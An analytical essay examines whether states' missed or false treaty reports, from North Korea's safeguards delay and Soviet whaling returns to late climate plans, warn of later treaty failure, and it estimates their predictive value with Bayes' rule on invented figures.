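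Iran's main commitment, not to acquire nuclear weapons, has not formally failed but is under severe strain. The agency's board voted in September 2026 to refer Iran's compliance to the Security Council. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving the treaty, as 刁 and 沙达提 reported in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (2026). By 23 November, members of parliament had registered bills to leave, according to Церковный (2026), in *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении ядерного*. Iran also told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but reaffirmed that it intended to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is* (2026).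 If Iran leaves, the lead time from March 2007 will be almost twenty years. A nuclear deal, its collapse and military attacks on Iran all happened in that period, and any of them would explain the exit better than a dispute over design information.

### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet bloc could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each party gave the others a detailed account of its holdings every December and accepted inspections to check it.

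President Vladimir Putin raised the possibility of a moratorium on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in April 2007, and in July he signed a decree suspending Russia's participation. The suspension took effect on 12 December 2007, days before the annual exchange of data. Russia complained that NATO members had refused to ratify a revised version of the treaty agreed in 1999, and that NATO had expanded to include states outside the treaty's limits. NATO members replied that they were waiting for Russia to withdraw its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised in 1999.

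Russia stopped sending data and receiving inspectors, but it also declared that the numerical limits no longer bound it, while saying it had no plans for a large build-up. The reporting lapse therefore happened at the same time as the failure of the main commitment and gave no advance warning. Putin's April speech was a better early warning.

The treaty's formal end came much later. NATO members kept giving Russia their own data for almost four years, until the United States and its allies stopped in November 2011. Russia left the treaty's consultative group in March 2015 and completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty too. The lead time from December 2007 to Russia's withdrawal is almost sixteen years, but the treaty had stopped restraining Russia long before it withdrew.

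Russia was breaking one part of the main commitment even before the data stopped. The treaty barred a party from stationing forces in another's territory without its consent, but Russian troops had remained in Moldova for years against its government's wishes. After the war of August 2008, Russia also stationed troops in two breakaway regions of Georgia. Governments could see both breaches without any data exchange. It was harder to judge whether Russia exceeded the numerical limits, because the evidence would have come from the missing returns.

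### New START

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia came into force in February 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two governments exchanged figures twice a year, notified each other of movements and launches, and could each make up to 18 inspections annually. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but they cannot show how many warheads sit on a missile, so inspectors had to check in person.

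The United States and Russia jointly suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The pause became a lapse in compliance on 8 August 2022, when Russia told the United States that it was exempting its facilities from inspection. Russia argued that sanctions imposed after its invasion of Ukraine affected flights and visas, preventing its inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. The American government denied that these obstacles existed. The treaty's commission, which might have resolved the dispute, was due to meet in Cairo on 29 November, but Russia postponed the meeting the day before without offering a new date.

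On 31 January 2023 the American government told Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty, citing its refusal to allow inspections or to meet in the treaty's commission. On 21 February Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. He accused the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of helping Ukraine attack Russian nuclear bomber bases. The suspension came six and a half months after Russia refused inspections. Russia then stopped sending its twice-yearly figures, and the United States withheld its own in response.

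Yet Russia also said that it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits until they expired, and the evidence suggests that it largely did. Its last declaration, in September 2022, reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The United States assessed that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of that year but might have exceeded it slightly at times. Without inspections, the United States could not certify that Russia was within the limit, but its later annual assessments found no large-scale breach.

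The refused inspections were close to a false alarm if the main commitment was the cap on warheads. But if the main commitment was to keep the treaty working as a system, they were the start of its failure rather than a warning of it. The treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 is no evidence either way. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the two sides used it in 2021, which fixed the expiry date eighteen months before Russia refused inspections. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired without a formal agreement to do so.

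### The missing American greenhouse gas inventory

Industrialised members of the 1992 UN climate convention must submit an inventory of their greenhouse gas emissions by 15 April each year. The United States missed the deadline in 2025, though it had largely completed the inventory and had not suspended or disputed the duty. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained the Environmental Protection Agency's draft under freedom of information law and published it in May.

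On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump directed the government to withdraw from the convention itself and from dozens of international organisations, saying that membership was contrary to American interests. He had ordered withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which contained the country's emissions target, on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. On 4 February he ordered a review of every international organisation and treaty to which the United States belonged, which led to the January 2026 decision. In March the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would reconsider the programme under which large emitters report their emissions. The missed inventory preceded the withdrawal from the convention by a little under nine months, but that interval overstates how much warning it gave, because the government had already rejected the main commitment and begun to examine the rest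 by the time the inventory was due.

The missing report did give some evidence about whether the United States would leave the convention as well as the Paris Agreement. During his first term Trump withdrew from the Paris Agreement, but his administration filed the inventory every year and stayed in the convention. An observer in early 2025 might have expected the same again, and the missing report was the first sign in the convention's routine business that this time would be different. The report was also easy to send, which makes its absence stronger evidence under the revealed-priority explanation. But it gave no advance warning of the decision on the emissions target, which the president had already announced.

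### Was the lapse minor, did it come first, and was it news?

| Case | First lapse | What followed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Safeguards agreement missing, June 1987 | Withdrawal notice, March 1993; exit, January 2003 | 5¾ years to the notice; 15½ to the exit |
| Iran | Early design information refused, March 2007 | Secret plant declared, September 2009; still in the treaty in late November 2026 | 2½ years to the declaration; none yet for the treaty |
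| Conventional forces | Data exchange stopped, December 2007 | Limits suspended the same day; exit, November 2023 | None for the limits; almost 16 years to the exit |
| New START | Inspections refused, August 2022 | Suspension, February 2023; warhead limit roughly kept until expiry | 6½ months to the suspension |
| US inventory | Report missing, April 2025 | Exit from the climate convention ordered, January 2026 | Almost 9 months, but 12 weeks after the order to leave Paris |

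Only two of these lapses were minor, in that they would have been easy to avoid. The United States could have sent a nearly finished inventory, and Iran could have reported its plans for Darkhovin in a letter. But reporting Fordow would have revealed Iran's secret, North Korea's agreement would have admitted inspectors to a plutonium plant, and the two Russian lapses removed the means of counting weapons. In arms control, a state that reports fully gives up military secrecy, so refusing to report can be a major decision in itself. Four of the five cases are therefore poor tests of whether lapses in trivial paperwork predict serious failure, and the fifth came too late to be a good test.

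North Korea and New START are the strongest cases of reporting failing before the main obligations, though North Korea had begun building its reactor years before its safeguards agreement was due. Whether Iran's reporting also failed first depends on when it decided to build at Fordow. In the other two cases, the government had announced its change of policy before the report was due.

New START offers the clearest example of a lapse that revealed something new. Russia had continued to exchange nuclear data after invading Ukraine in February 2022, and its refusal of inspections that August showed that it no longer meant to keep the treaty separate from the war. The United States had six months to respond. It pressed for inspections and a meeting of the treaty's commission but got neither. In North Korea's case, the missed deadline revealed less than satellite pictures did, and the plutonium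 samples of 1992 revealed the most. Those samples came from inspections that could begin only after North Korea had belatedly done what the deadline required.

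## Which commitments failed while the reports kept arriving?

North Korea's false report of 1992 was a single document, but the Soviet Union submitted declarations about its biological laboratories every year from 1987 while running a secret germ weapons programme.

Checking only whether reports have arrived misses two kinds of failure. In the first, the reports are false or leave out something important, as with Soviet biological weapons, Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, Soviet whaling and CFC-11, a banned refrigerant and foaming gas. In the second, a government reports truthfully and then lawfully withdraws from the agreement, as Canada did from the Kyoto Protocol and five European states did from the Mine Ban Treaty. A false report counts as a lapse, but anyone who checked the filing record at the time would have seen little wrong in any of these cases.

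### Soviet biological weapons: 35 declarations in 35 years

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations instead, covering their high-security laboratories and any unusual outbreaks of disease. The first were due on 15 October 1987 and later ones on 15 April each year, according to *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), a paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that serves the treaty.

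The Soviet Union was one of only 17 states that filed in the first year. Russia continued filing after 1991, and by 2021 the two had together filed 35 times out of 35. Only eight other states had a perfect record, including the United States, Britain and Canada. Nauru, Samoa and Zambia had never filed. Ranking members by filing record would therefore have put the Soviet Union and Russia, which had the largest known violation, in joint first place, and several states with nothing to hide at the bottom.

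*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the decision to expand the programme to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities. Some were reserve plants that together could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The main commitment had therefore failed by March 1975 at the latest, twelve years before the first declaration was due.

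The declarations gave outsiders a little help in discovering the breach. In 1979 an anthrax epidemic in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed 64 people, by the Soviet count. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the United States blamed a leak from a secret weapons factory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist writing in the newsletter of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (1991), pointed out that the Soviet Union had listed the suspected site in its declarations. The entry was correct about the building but misleading about its purpose. Meselson also quoted a February 1991 report to Congress in which President George H. W. Bush welcomed the Soviet data but said that illegal work was continuing and that the Soviet Union had left some suspected facilities off its list.

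A declared site at least gave other governments something to ask about. The State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989) records one such exchange. The United States asked in July 1988 exactly where the Sverdlovsk facility was. The Soviet Union answered in August and corrected its answer in December. In May 1989, ten months after its original question, the United States asked for further clarification.

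*Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) recounts that, since 1984, the United States had publicly accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive programme. Governments therefore had a warning, but not one they could rely on. American officials had also accused the Soviet Union of involvement in toxin attacks in Southeast Asia. Samples of the supposed poison, known as yellow rain, proved to be full of pollen, and Meselson attributed them to honey bee droppings. In the late 1980s, a neutral government had to weigh a complete set of Soviet declarations against the claims of an accuser that was right about one charge and apparently wrong about another.

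In late October 1989, the director of one of the programme's main research centres defected to Britain. He described the programme to British and American officials, who confronted the Soviet government the following spring. Ken Alibek, a manager in the programme, brought the Soviet reply to the deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov. In Alibek's account, reproduced in a University of Maryland (2013) presentation, Karpov said he knew "none of what is written here is true". Karpov was referring to the reply, not the yearly declarations, but his remark shows that at least one senior diplomat knowingly handled false official answers. According to Leitenberg, Mikhail Gorbachev also knew of the programme and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders.

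President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. In a joint statement that September, the US, UK and Russian governments said that Russia had ended offensive research and filed a new declaration. The form by then included a section on past weapons programmes, and Russia agreed to clarify what it had written there. Russia kept filing every year, but Ford notes that decades later American officials still found that its filings since 1992 had not shown whether it had destroyed the old programme or converted it to peaceful uses.

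### Iraq: a quarter of the site

Before 1991, the IAEA sent inspectors twice a year to check Iraq's declared nuclear facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Iraq was hiding part of its nuclear programme next to those facilities. The declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a former member of the team that later uncovered the programme.

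In November 1981, five months after Israel had bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha, two inspectors visited and found no evidence of non-compliance. They may well have been right at the time. Gruemm, then head of the agency's safeguards department, explained in the same period that inspectors should allow for the possibility of cheating in every state, but that it was not their task to speculate about what a particular state intended. This was fair to the states under inspection, but it meant that a clean inspection showed only that the declared material was in order, not whether Iraq wanted nuclear weapons.

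Iraq's accounts of its declared fuel were largely accurate. When inspectors returned after the 1991 Gulf War, they soon located most of the material they had previously monitored, some of it in pits on farmland where Iraqi staff had buried it during the bombing. But Iraq had also cheated inside the declared facilities, so better coverage of the site would not have been enough on its own. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) describes a clandestine programme to make uranium fuel, irradiate it in a reactor under inspection, and extract plutonium from it, though the quantity was only about six grams.

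The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything relevant to nuclear weapons and gave the agency the right to look for itself. Iraq replied on 18 April that it had nothing to declare, then on 27 April admitted to some additional material and facilities. In late June inspectors acting on intelligence were refused entry to a military camp, but from a water tower they saw a convoy leaving by the back. They chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment for enriching uranium. On 7 July Iraq declared a large enrichment programme, and on 18 July the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. Each of Iraq's three declarations was more truthful than the last, and Iraq added the most when it could no longer deny what inspectors had seen.

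An IAEA retrospective argues that the wider powers inspectors gained after 1991 would have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings. The claim is plausible for those buildings but weaker for Iraq as a whole. The main enrichment plant was at Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, and inspectors would first have needed a reason to go there.

### Soviet whaling: one humpback reported in eighteen

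The 1946 whaling convention required whalers to report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they caught. The International Whaling Commission used these returns to set catch limits. From 1948 Soviet fleets killed protected species and undersized animals on a large scale and falsified the returns. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, reconstructed the true catches from declassified industry reports and interviews with former whalers and scientists. They estimate that the Soviet Union killed about 534,000 whales and left almost 180,000 of them unreported.

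| Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

The humpback figure is robust. Clapham et al. (2005), in *Humpback Whale Catches in the Southern Ocean*, had earlier counted 48,702 caught from 1947 to 1973, compared with the same 2,710 reported. Oddly, the Soviet Union reported catching more fin whales than it did. Ivashchenko and Clapham suggest that officials may have needed enough legal whales on paper to account for the whale products, though they are not certain.

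Truthful reports on Soviet whaling existed, but they stayed inside the country. State planners set production targets without regard to how many whales were left, and crews that met them earned bonuses of 25 to 60 percent of their salary. Inspectors on one North Pacific fleet wrote in 1966 that 73 percent of its catch broke the whaling rules, and explained that the fleet could not have approached its target otherwise. The government therefore had fairly good information about its own violations, but it kept one set of figures for running the industry and sent a different set abroad.

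The false reports also led the commission to adopt a harmful rule. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and reduced the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards the smaller females, which were already in trouble. If the Soviet Union had sent no reports, the commission would at least have known that it was missing data.

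There were other signs of trouble. Shore stations in Australia and New Zealand closed because the humpbacks had disappeared. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that many members of the commission knew the Soviet Union was whaling illegally but probably had no idea how much. The Soviet Union also spent years opposing a plan to put international observers on whaling ships. Outsiders could learn more from this resistance than from Soviet catch returns, although other whaling nations also helped to block or delay stricter rules. Large-scale illegal catches ended when the observers arrived in 1972, though some fleets kept falsifying data for a few more years.

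Scientists who had been ordered to help hide the full record eventually revealed it. One Soviet biologist kept the true figures in a potato cellar, according to the journal Science. Another, Yuri Mikhalev, passed them to colleagues in other laboratories and complained so loudly about the fake data that he lost his research job. A senior Russian scientist admitted the deception in 1993, 45 years after it began and six years after the last Soviet fleet stopped whaling.

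### CFC-11: a false return that its author may have believed

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used in refrigeration and insulating foam. It destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol required all countries to end production by 2010, apart from small exemptions. Member countries reported production close to zero from 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone appeared to be making it again.

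They did not need anyone's returns to find this out. The amount of a long-lived gas in the atmosphere, *B*, changes according to

change in *B* per year = *E* − *B*/*τ*

where *E* is yearly emissions and *τ* is the gas's average lifetime, about fifty years for CFC-11. Scientists measure *B* in air samples from remote stations and know *τ* approximately, so they can solve for *E*. With production at an end, emissions should come only from old foam and equipment, and should slowly fall. The concentration did decline at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, but after that it declined only about half as fast. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter.

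A change in upper-atmosphere circulation could produce part of the same effect, and their more detailed models indicated that the true rise might be as little as half that size. Two other observations pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which implied a northern source, and CFC-11 levels at Mauna Loa in Hawaii had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial pollutants.

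In 2019, also in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues attributed much of the rise to eastern China. They used frequent measurements from two stations downwind of China, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the concentration jumps when the wind carries polluted air from the mainland. They used wind models to trace these jumps back to the regions the air had crossed. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. They could not locate the source of the rest because large parts of the world have no station close enough to detect regional emissions.

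The Soviet and Iraqi governments knew what their false reports left out, but China's central government may well have believed the figures it sent in. Its returns covered the production its authorities knew about, and illegal producers had no reason to report theirs. Foam makers admitted to investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they were using CFC-11, and cited its low price. China later tightened enforcement, which fits a government that had believed its figures but would also fit one embarrassed by exposure. By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had returned to roughly their level before the rise.

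### Canada: accurate inventories of a missed target

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to keep its average greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 at 6 percent below their 1990 level. It submitted the required inventory every year. Its one notable procedural lapse was missing the deadline to set up its national registry, an electronic account for trading emission allowances. The protocol's compliance committee took up the matter in 2008 and dropped it within months because the registry was working by then.

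On 12 December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. He said that meeting the target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, and argued that the protocol could not work without the United States and China, neither of which had to cut emissions under it. The withdrawal took legal effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the period that Canada's target covered, so Canada avoided a formal finding of non-compliance.

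Canada's filing record gave no sign that it would withdraw, but the emissions figures in its inventories did, several years ahead. Emissions in 2009 were about 17 percent above the 1990 level, even after a recession. Rona Ambrose, a previous environment minister, had also said in 2006 that the target was impossible to reach. Whoever monitors a commitment of this kind needs to compare the reported numbers with the promise, which takes a little more effort than checking that the reports arrived.

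### The Mine Ban Treaty: a changed threat

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits the use, production and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines. Its members must report every April on their stockpiles, the mines they have destroyed and those they keep for training. Finland and Poland joined in 2012, and by 2016 each had carried out an expensive commitment by destroying about a million mines.

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, citing the growing military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus. Finland announced the same intention two weeks later. A state can withdraw on six months' notice, provided it is not at war when the notice expires. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

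No dispute over transparency reports preceded these withdrawals, and nobody had accused any of the five of hiding mines. Only a year-by-year count of their returns could rule out an occasional late or missing one, but such a gap would hardly have predicted the exits, which had a public cause unrelated to reporting. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had changed what these governments thought they needed to defend their borders. Their earlier reports truthfully described what they had done while they still wanted to be bound by the treaty.

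### Arrival, truth and willingness

A filing record shows only whether a report arrived. It takes different evidence to tell whether the report is true and whether its author still wants to keep the commitment.

A report can be checked only against evidence that the reporting party doesn't control, and the type of evidence largely determined how long discovery took. Air sampling revealed the new CFC-11 emissions about five years after they began. A defector exposed the Soviet programme more than fourteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, and the whaling fraud took 45 years to come out. The emissions were easier to detect partly because gas spreads around the world, while a laboratory can be closed to outsiders. But the air stations were also running before anyone suspected a problem, whereas nobody can arrange in advance for a well-informed official to defect.

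Even false reports had some value, because they committed governments to definite claims that independent measurements could contradict. Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11, so scientists could treat a rise in emissions as a sign of a breach. Without those reports, legal production would have been an obvious explanation.

The size and direction of an error also matter. *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft's article on arms control verification, classes incorrect data and missed deadlines as technical violations, separate from breaches of real military significance. That is sensible for honest mistakes, but the Soviet whaling returns were also incorrect data, and they concealed the destruction of the stocks that the convention was meant to protect. Random mistakes should go in both directions and shrink when someone points them out. An error that repeatedly favours the reporting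 party and persists after someone questions it deserves the same attention as a breach.

Willingness is harder to check, because a government can be sincere for years and then change its mind. Better auditing would have made no difference in Canada or Finland, because their reports were already truthful. An observer would have learned more from watching how much of a burden the commitment had become, what ministers were saying about it, and whether the circumstances in which the government had signed still held. Even so, governments in similar circumstances can choose differently. Norway also borders Russia, belongs to NATO and had the same invasion to consider, but it stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty.

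## How much should one missed report change our estimate?

Most missed reports lead to nothing worse. How much one should raise our estimate of the chance of failure depends on how often parties that keep their commitments also miss reports. The filing records of several large treaties suggest that they do so very often.

### How common are harmless lapses?

A record 113 members of the Biological Weapons Convention filed their yearly declarations in 2024, but that was only about 60 percent of the membership. Guthrie (2025), in *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6*, counted another 101 declarations by 11 August 2025, when the treaty had 189 members. The head of the treaty's support unit told a meeting in Geneva that month that only 67 members had met the 15 April deadline, up from 39 in 2020, and that 35 had never filed (United Nations, 2025, transcript). The declarations are not legally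 binding, and Shearer, Potter and colleagues note in *BWC confidence-building measures* that fewer than half of the members filed each year until 2021.

About seventy members filed nothing in 2024. Without inspectors, nobody can prove that they are innocent, but governments have publicly accused only a handful of them of working on biological weapons, and it is very unlikely that all seventy were hiding something.

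The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, requires members to report their exports and imports by 31 May each year. By 27 August 2026, 70 of the 115 members that owed a report for 2025 (61 percent) had filed one, according to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026). 41 percent had filed on time, and the on-time rate has never risen above 50 percent in the treaty's eleven reporting years.

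Many of the missing reports turn out to be late. By the members' 2024 conference, 57 percent of the reports for 2023 had arrived. Two years later the figure was 72 percent, so about a third of the missing reports had come in. Some reports arrive years late. Between March and August 2026, three countries that are not significant arms exporters, the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles, sent in a total of eleven overdue reports, the oldest of which covered 2017.

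Nearly every government missed the deadline for the latest national climate plans. Parties to the Paris Agreement owe a new plan every five years, and the 2025 round was due on 10 February. Carbon Brief (2025) counted 13 of 195 parties on time, while IISD's *15 of 195 Parties to Paris Agreement Meet Deadline* (2025) lists 15. By 19 June, only 22 countries had submitted new targets, according to NewClimate Institute's *Climate Action Tracker's mid-year check on 2035 climate plans* (2025). The UN Development Programme counted 128 by the end of the year. In July 2026, 45 plans were still missing, according to Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). About 70 percent of parties had therefore filed late.

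A shortage of officials cannot explain all of this. The latecomers included every Nordic country, according to UNRIC's *None of the Nordic countries submitted climate plans before deadline* (2025). Countries had also been slow in the previous round, and one commentator quoted by Argus Media (2025) called the unenforceable deadline of 10 February 2025 "arbitrary". The United States was one of the few countries to meet it, even though it was leaving the agreement. President Joe Biden's administration submitted a plan in December 2024, knowing that his successor, Donald Trump, meant to withdraw, and Trump ordered the withdrawal three weeks before the deadline.

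### Lapses that help can cure

The support unit gives mostly ordinary administrative reasons for states' failure to file biological declarations. Some officials have no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. Others lack technical knowledge, staff or time. Of about 60 officials surveyed at a workshop in late 2024, a third said the declaration took them more than two weeks, and almost half said they needed guidance or substantial help. The effort brings little reward, since only 7 percent regularly read other countries' declarations.

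Since 2022 the unit has run 55 training events, and the number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. States that ask for training may already be keen to file, so the training probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

From 1991, richer members of the Montreal Protocol paid through a common fund for ozone offices and staff in developing countries that had failed to report in the treaty's early years. Reporting later became almost universal, and many of these countries also cut their use of the banned chemicals as agreed. The fund also paid for factories to switch to substitutes, so we cannot separate the effect of the extra staff from that of the new equipment.

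Even a more alarming lapse is not always followed by a worse violation. In August 2004 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. South Korean scientists had also separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s. The government said the scientists had enriched the uranium without its knowledge. It had just accepted an agreement that gave inspectors wider access, so the experiments might have been discovered anyway. In November the agency's board expressed serious concern about the failure to report, but it noted that the quantities were small and that there was no sign that the work had continued. It did not refer South Korea to the Security Council. In 2008 the agency concluded that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

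### Bayes' rule, with an invented example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is simplest when stated in odds, meaning the chance that a commitment will fail divided by the chance that it will hold:

odds after a lapse = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a lapse is among commitments that later fail than among those that hold.

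In a hypothetical set of 100 commitments, 20 fail. A lapse comes before 12 of the 20 failures, and lapses also occur in 24 of the 80 commitments that hold.

| Invented figures | Failed | Held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lapse** | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| **No lapse** | 8 | 56 | 64 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Before anyone looks at the reports, the odds of failure are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Lapses occur in 60 percent of the failures and 30 percent of the successes, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds after a lapse are therefore 0.5, or a 33 percent chance of failure. In the table, 12 of the 36 commitments with a lapse failed, which is the same 33 percent.

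A clean record is less informative. It occurs in 40 percent of the failures and 70 percent of the successes, a ratio of about 0.57, so it lowers the chance of failure from 20 percent to 12.5 percent. Eight of the 20 failures have a clean record and so come without warning.

The value of a missed report as a warning depends heavily on how rarely reliable parties miss one. If only 4 of the 80 successful commitments had a lapse, instead of the original 24, the likelihood ratio would rise to 12 and the chance of failure after a lapse would rise to 75 percent. If those 24 lapses remained but a lapse had also come before all 20 failures, the chance would be only 45 percent.

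The base rate matters as much as the likelihood ratio. If only 2 commitments in 100 fail, a lapse with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the chance of failure to about 4 percent, and a lapse with a ratio of 12 raises it to about 20 percent. An observer who forgets how rarely states abandon treaties will overreact to almost any lapse.

### The most that a common lapse can reveal

If almost everyone misses a deadline, missing it can't be strong evidence that a particular commitment will fail. The chance of failure after a lapse is at most the base rate of failure divided by the share of all commitments with a lapse, and it reaches that limit only if every failed commitment had a lapse first. The table below shows this limit for the actual reporting rates, keeping the invented base rate of 20 percent.

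| Lapse | Share of members | Highest possible chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Climate plan not filed by 10 February 2025 | 92% | 22% |
| Biological declaration not filed by 15 April 2025 | 65% | 31% |
| Arms trade report for 2025 still missing in late August 2026 | 39% | 51% |

A late climate plan could thus raise the estimate by two percentage points at most. That limit rises as countries that were late for innocent reasons submit their plans. By July 2026 fewer than a quarter of countries still lacked a plan, and the highest possible estimate had risen above 80 percent. The true figure could still be far lower, because the countries without a plan may simply have the weakest governments.

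Changemakr Asia reports that twelve of the 45 had also ignored repeated enquiries from the committee that oversees compliance. Silence after an enquiry is rarer than a missed deadline and less likely to be due to forgetfulness, so it could be more informative. However, a government in the middle of a war or a financial crisis may also leave enquiries unanswered.

Several lapses by the same party can be weaker evidence when they share a cause. Two missed reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would together raise a 20 percent chance of failure to 50 percent if they were independent. But if one overworked official was responsible for both, the second adds almost no evidence.

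### Whose lapse, and compared with what?

Averages can hide lapses that matter. Suppose that 50 of the 100 invented commitments belong to a rich, well-staffed group and 50 to a poor one, and that 10 fail in each group.

| Invented figures | Lapse, then failed | Lapse, but held | Likelihood ratio | Chance of failure after a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor actors | 7 of 10 | 22 of 40 | 1.3 | 24% |
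| Rich actors | 5 of 10 | 2 of 40 | 10 | 71% |

These are the same 36 lapses as before. Among the poor actors, a lapse barely changes the estimate because more than half of those that keep their commitments also miss reports. Rich actors that keep their commitments rarely miss reports, so each lapse among the rich actors deserves attention. Using the overall figure of 33 percent for both groups would make us too suspicious of the poor actors and not suspicious enough of the rich ones.

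An observer needs to know whether this actor would have filed if it meant to keep its word, and wealth is only a rough guide to that. The Nordic governments could easily afford to write a climate plan, but their lateness was unremarkable because many other governments that could afford one were late too. South Korea had plenty of nuclear expertise and money, and its undeclared experiments were unusual, yet they too were a false alarm. North Korea's overdue safeguards agreement stood out in 1990 only because the country was known to have significant nuclear facilities.

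It is better to compare a missed report with the actor's own record. According to the United Nations transcript, 63 members of the Biological Weapons Convention filed reports in every one of the six years to 2025. If one of them stopped, that would deserve more attention than another missed report from a state that has never filed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regular filer misses 3 percent of its reports while it intends to keep a commitment and 18 percent once it begins to abandon it. A single miss then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises a 20 percent chance of failure to 60 percent. If another actor's rates are 50 percent and 60 percent, the ratio is 1.2, and a miss raises the same 20 percent chance only to 23 percent.

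A change in an actor's reporting can also have an innocent cause. In the survey of officials who prepare biological declarations, 42 percent had done the job for only one or two years. With such short tenures, a single resignation might end a long run of punctual filing. It helps to check whether similar actors had trouble that year, and whether the actor missed unrelated reports at the same time, since a change of staff is likely to disrupt several of them.

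The same caution applies to a whole treaty. Nijs shows that 72 percent of Arms Trade Treaty reports for 2015 had arrived by the first conference after the reporting year, compared with 61 percent for 2025. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that the treaty is weakening, because the number of members that owed a report rose from 61 to 115 over the same period, and the states that joined later may always have been worse at paperwork. In February 2025, 60 percent of members had filed every annual report they owed and another 18 percent had filed some, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *WGTR Chair Report to CSP11* (2025). To find out whether the treaty is weakening, one would have to follow the original members separately and see whether those that once filed every year have stopped.

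### Why famous cases cannot supply the numbers

The best-known historical cases are a poor sample for estimating the likelihood ratio. Investigators examined North Korea's withdrawal, Soviet whaling and Iraq's nuclear programme because something had gone badly wrong, so these cases show almost nothing about lapses by parties that kept their word.

In the first invented example, a historian who studied only the 20 failures would find lapses in 12 of them and might conclude that most failures follow a warning. But the historian would find the same thing if 48 of the 80 successful commitments also had lapses. The rate would then be 60 percent in both groups, and a lapse would not help predict failure. In practice, even the 60 percent may be too high, because people are more likely to write about a failure if someone ignored a warning.

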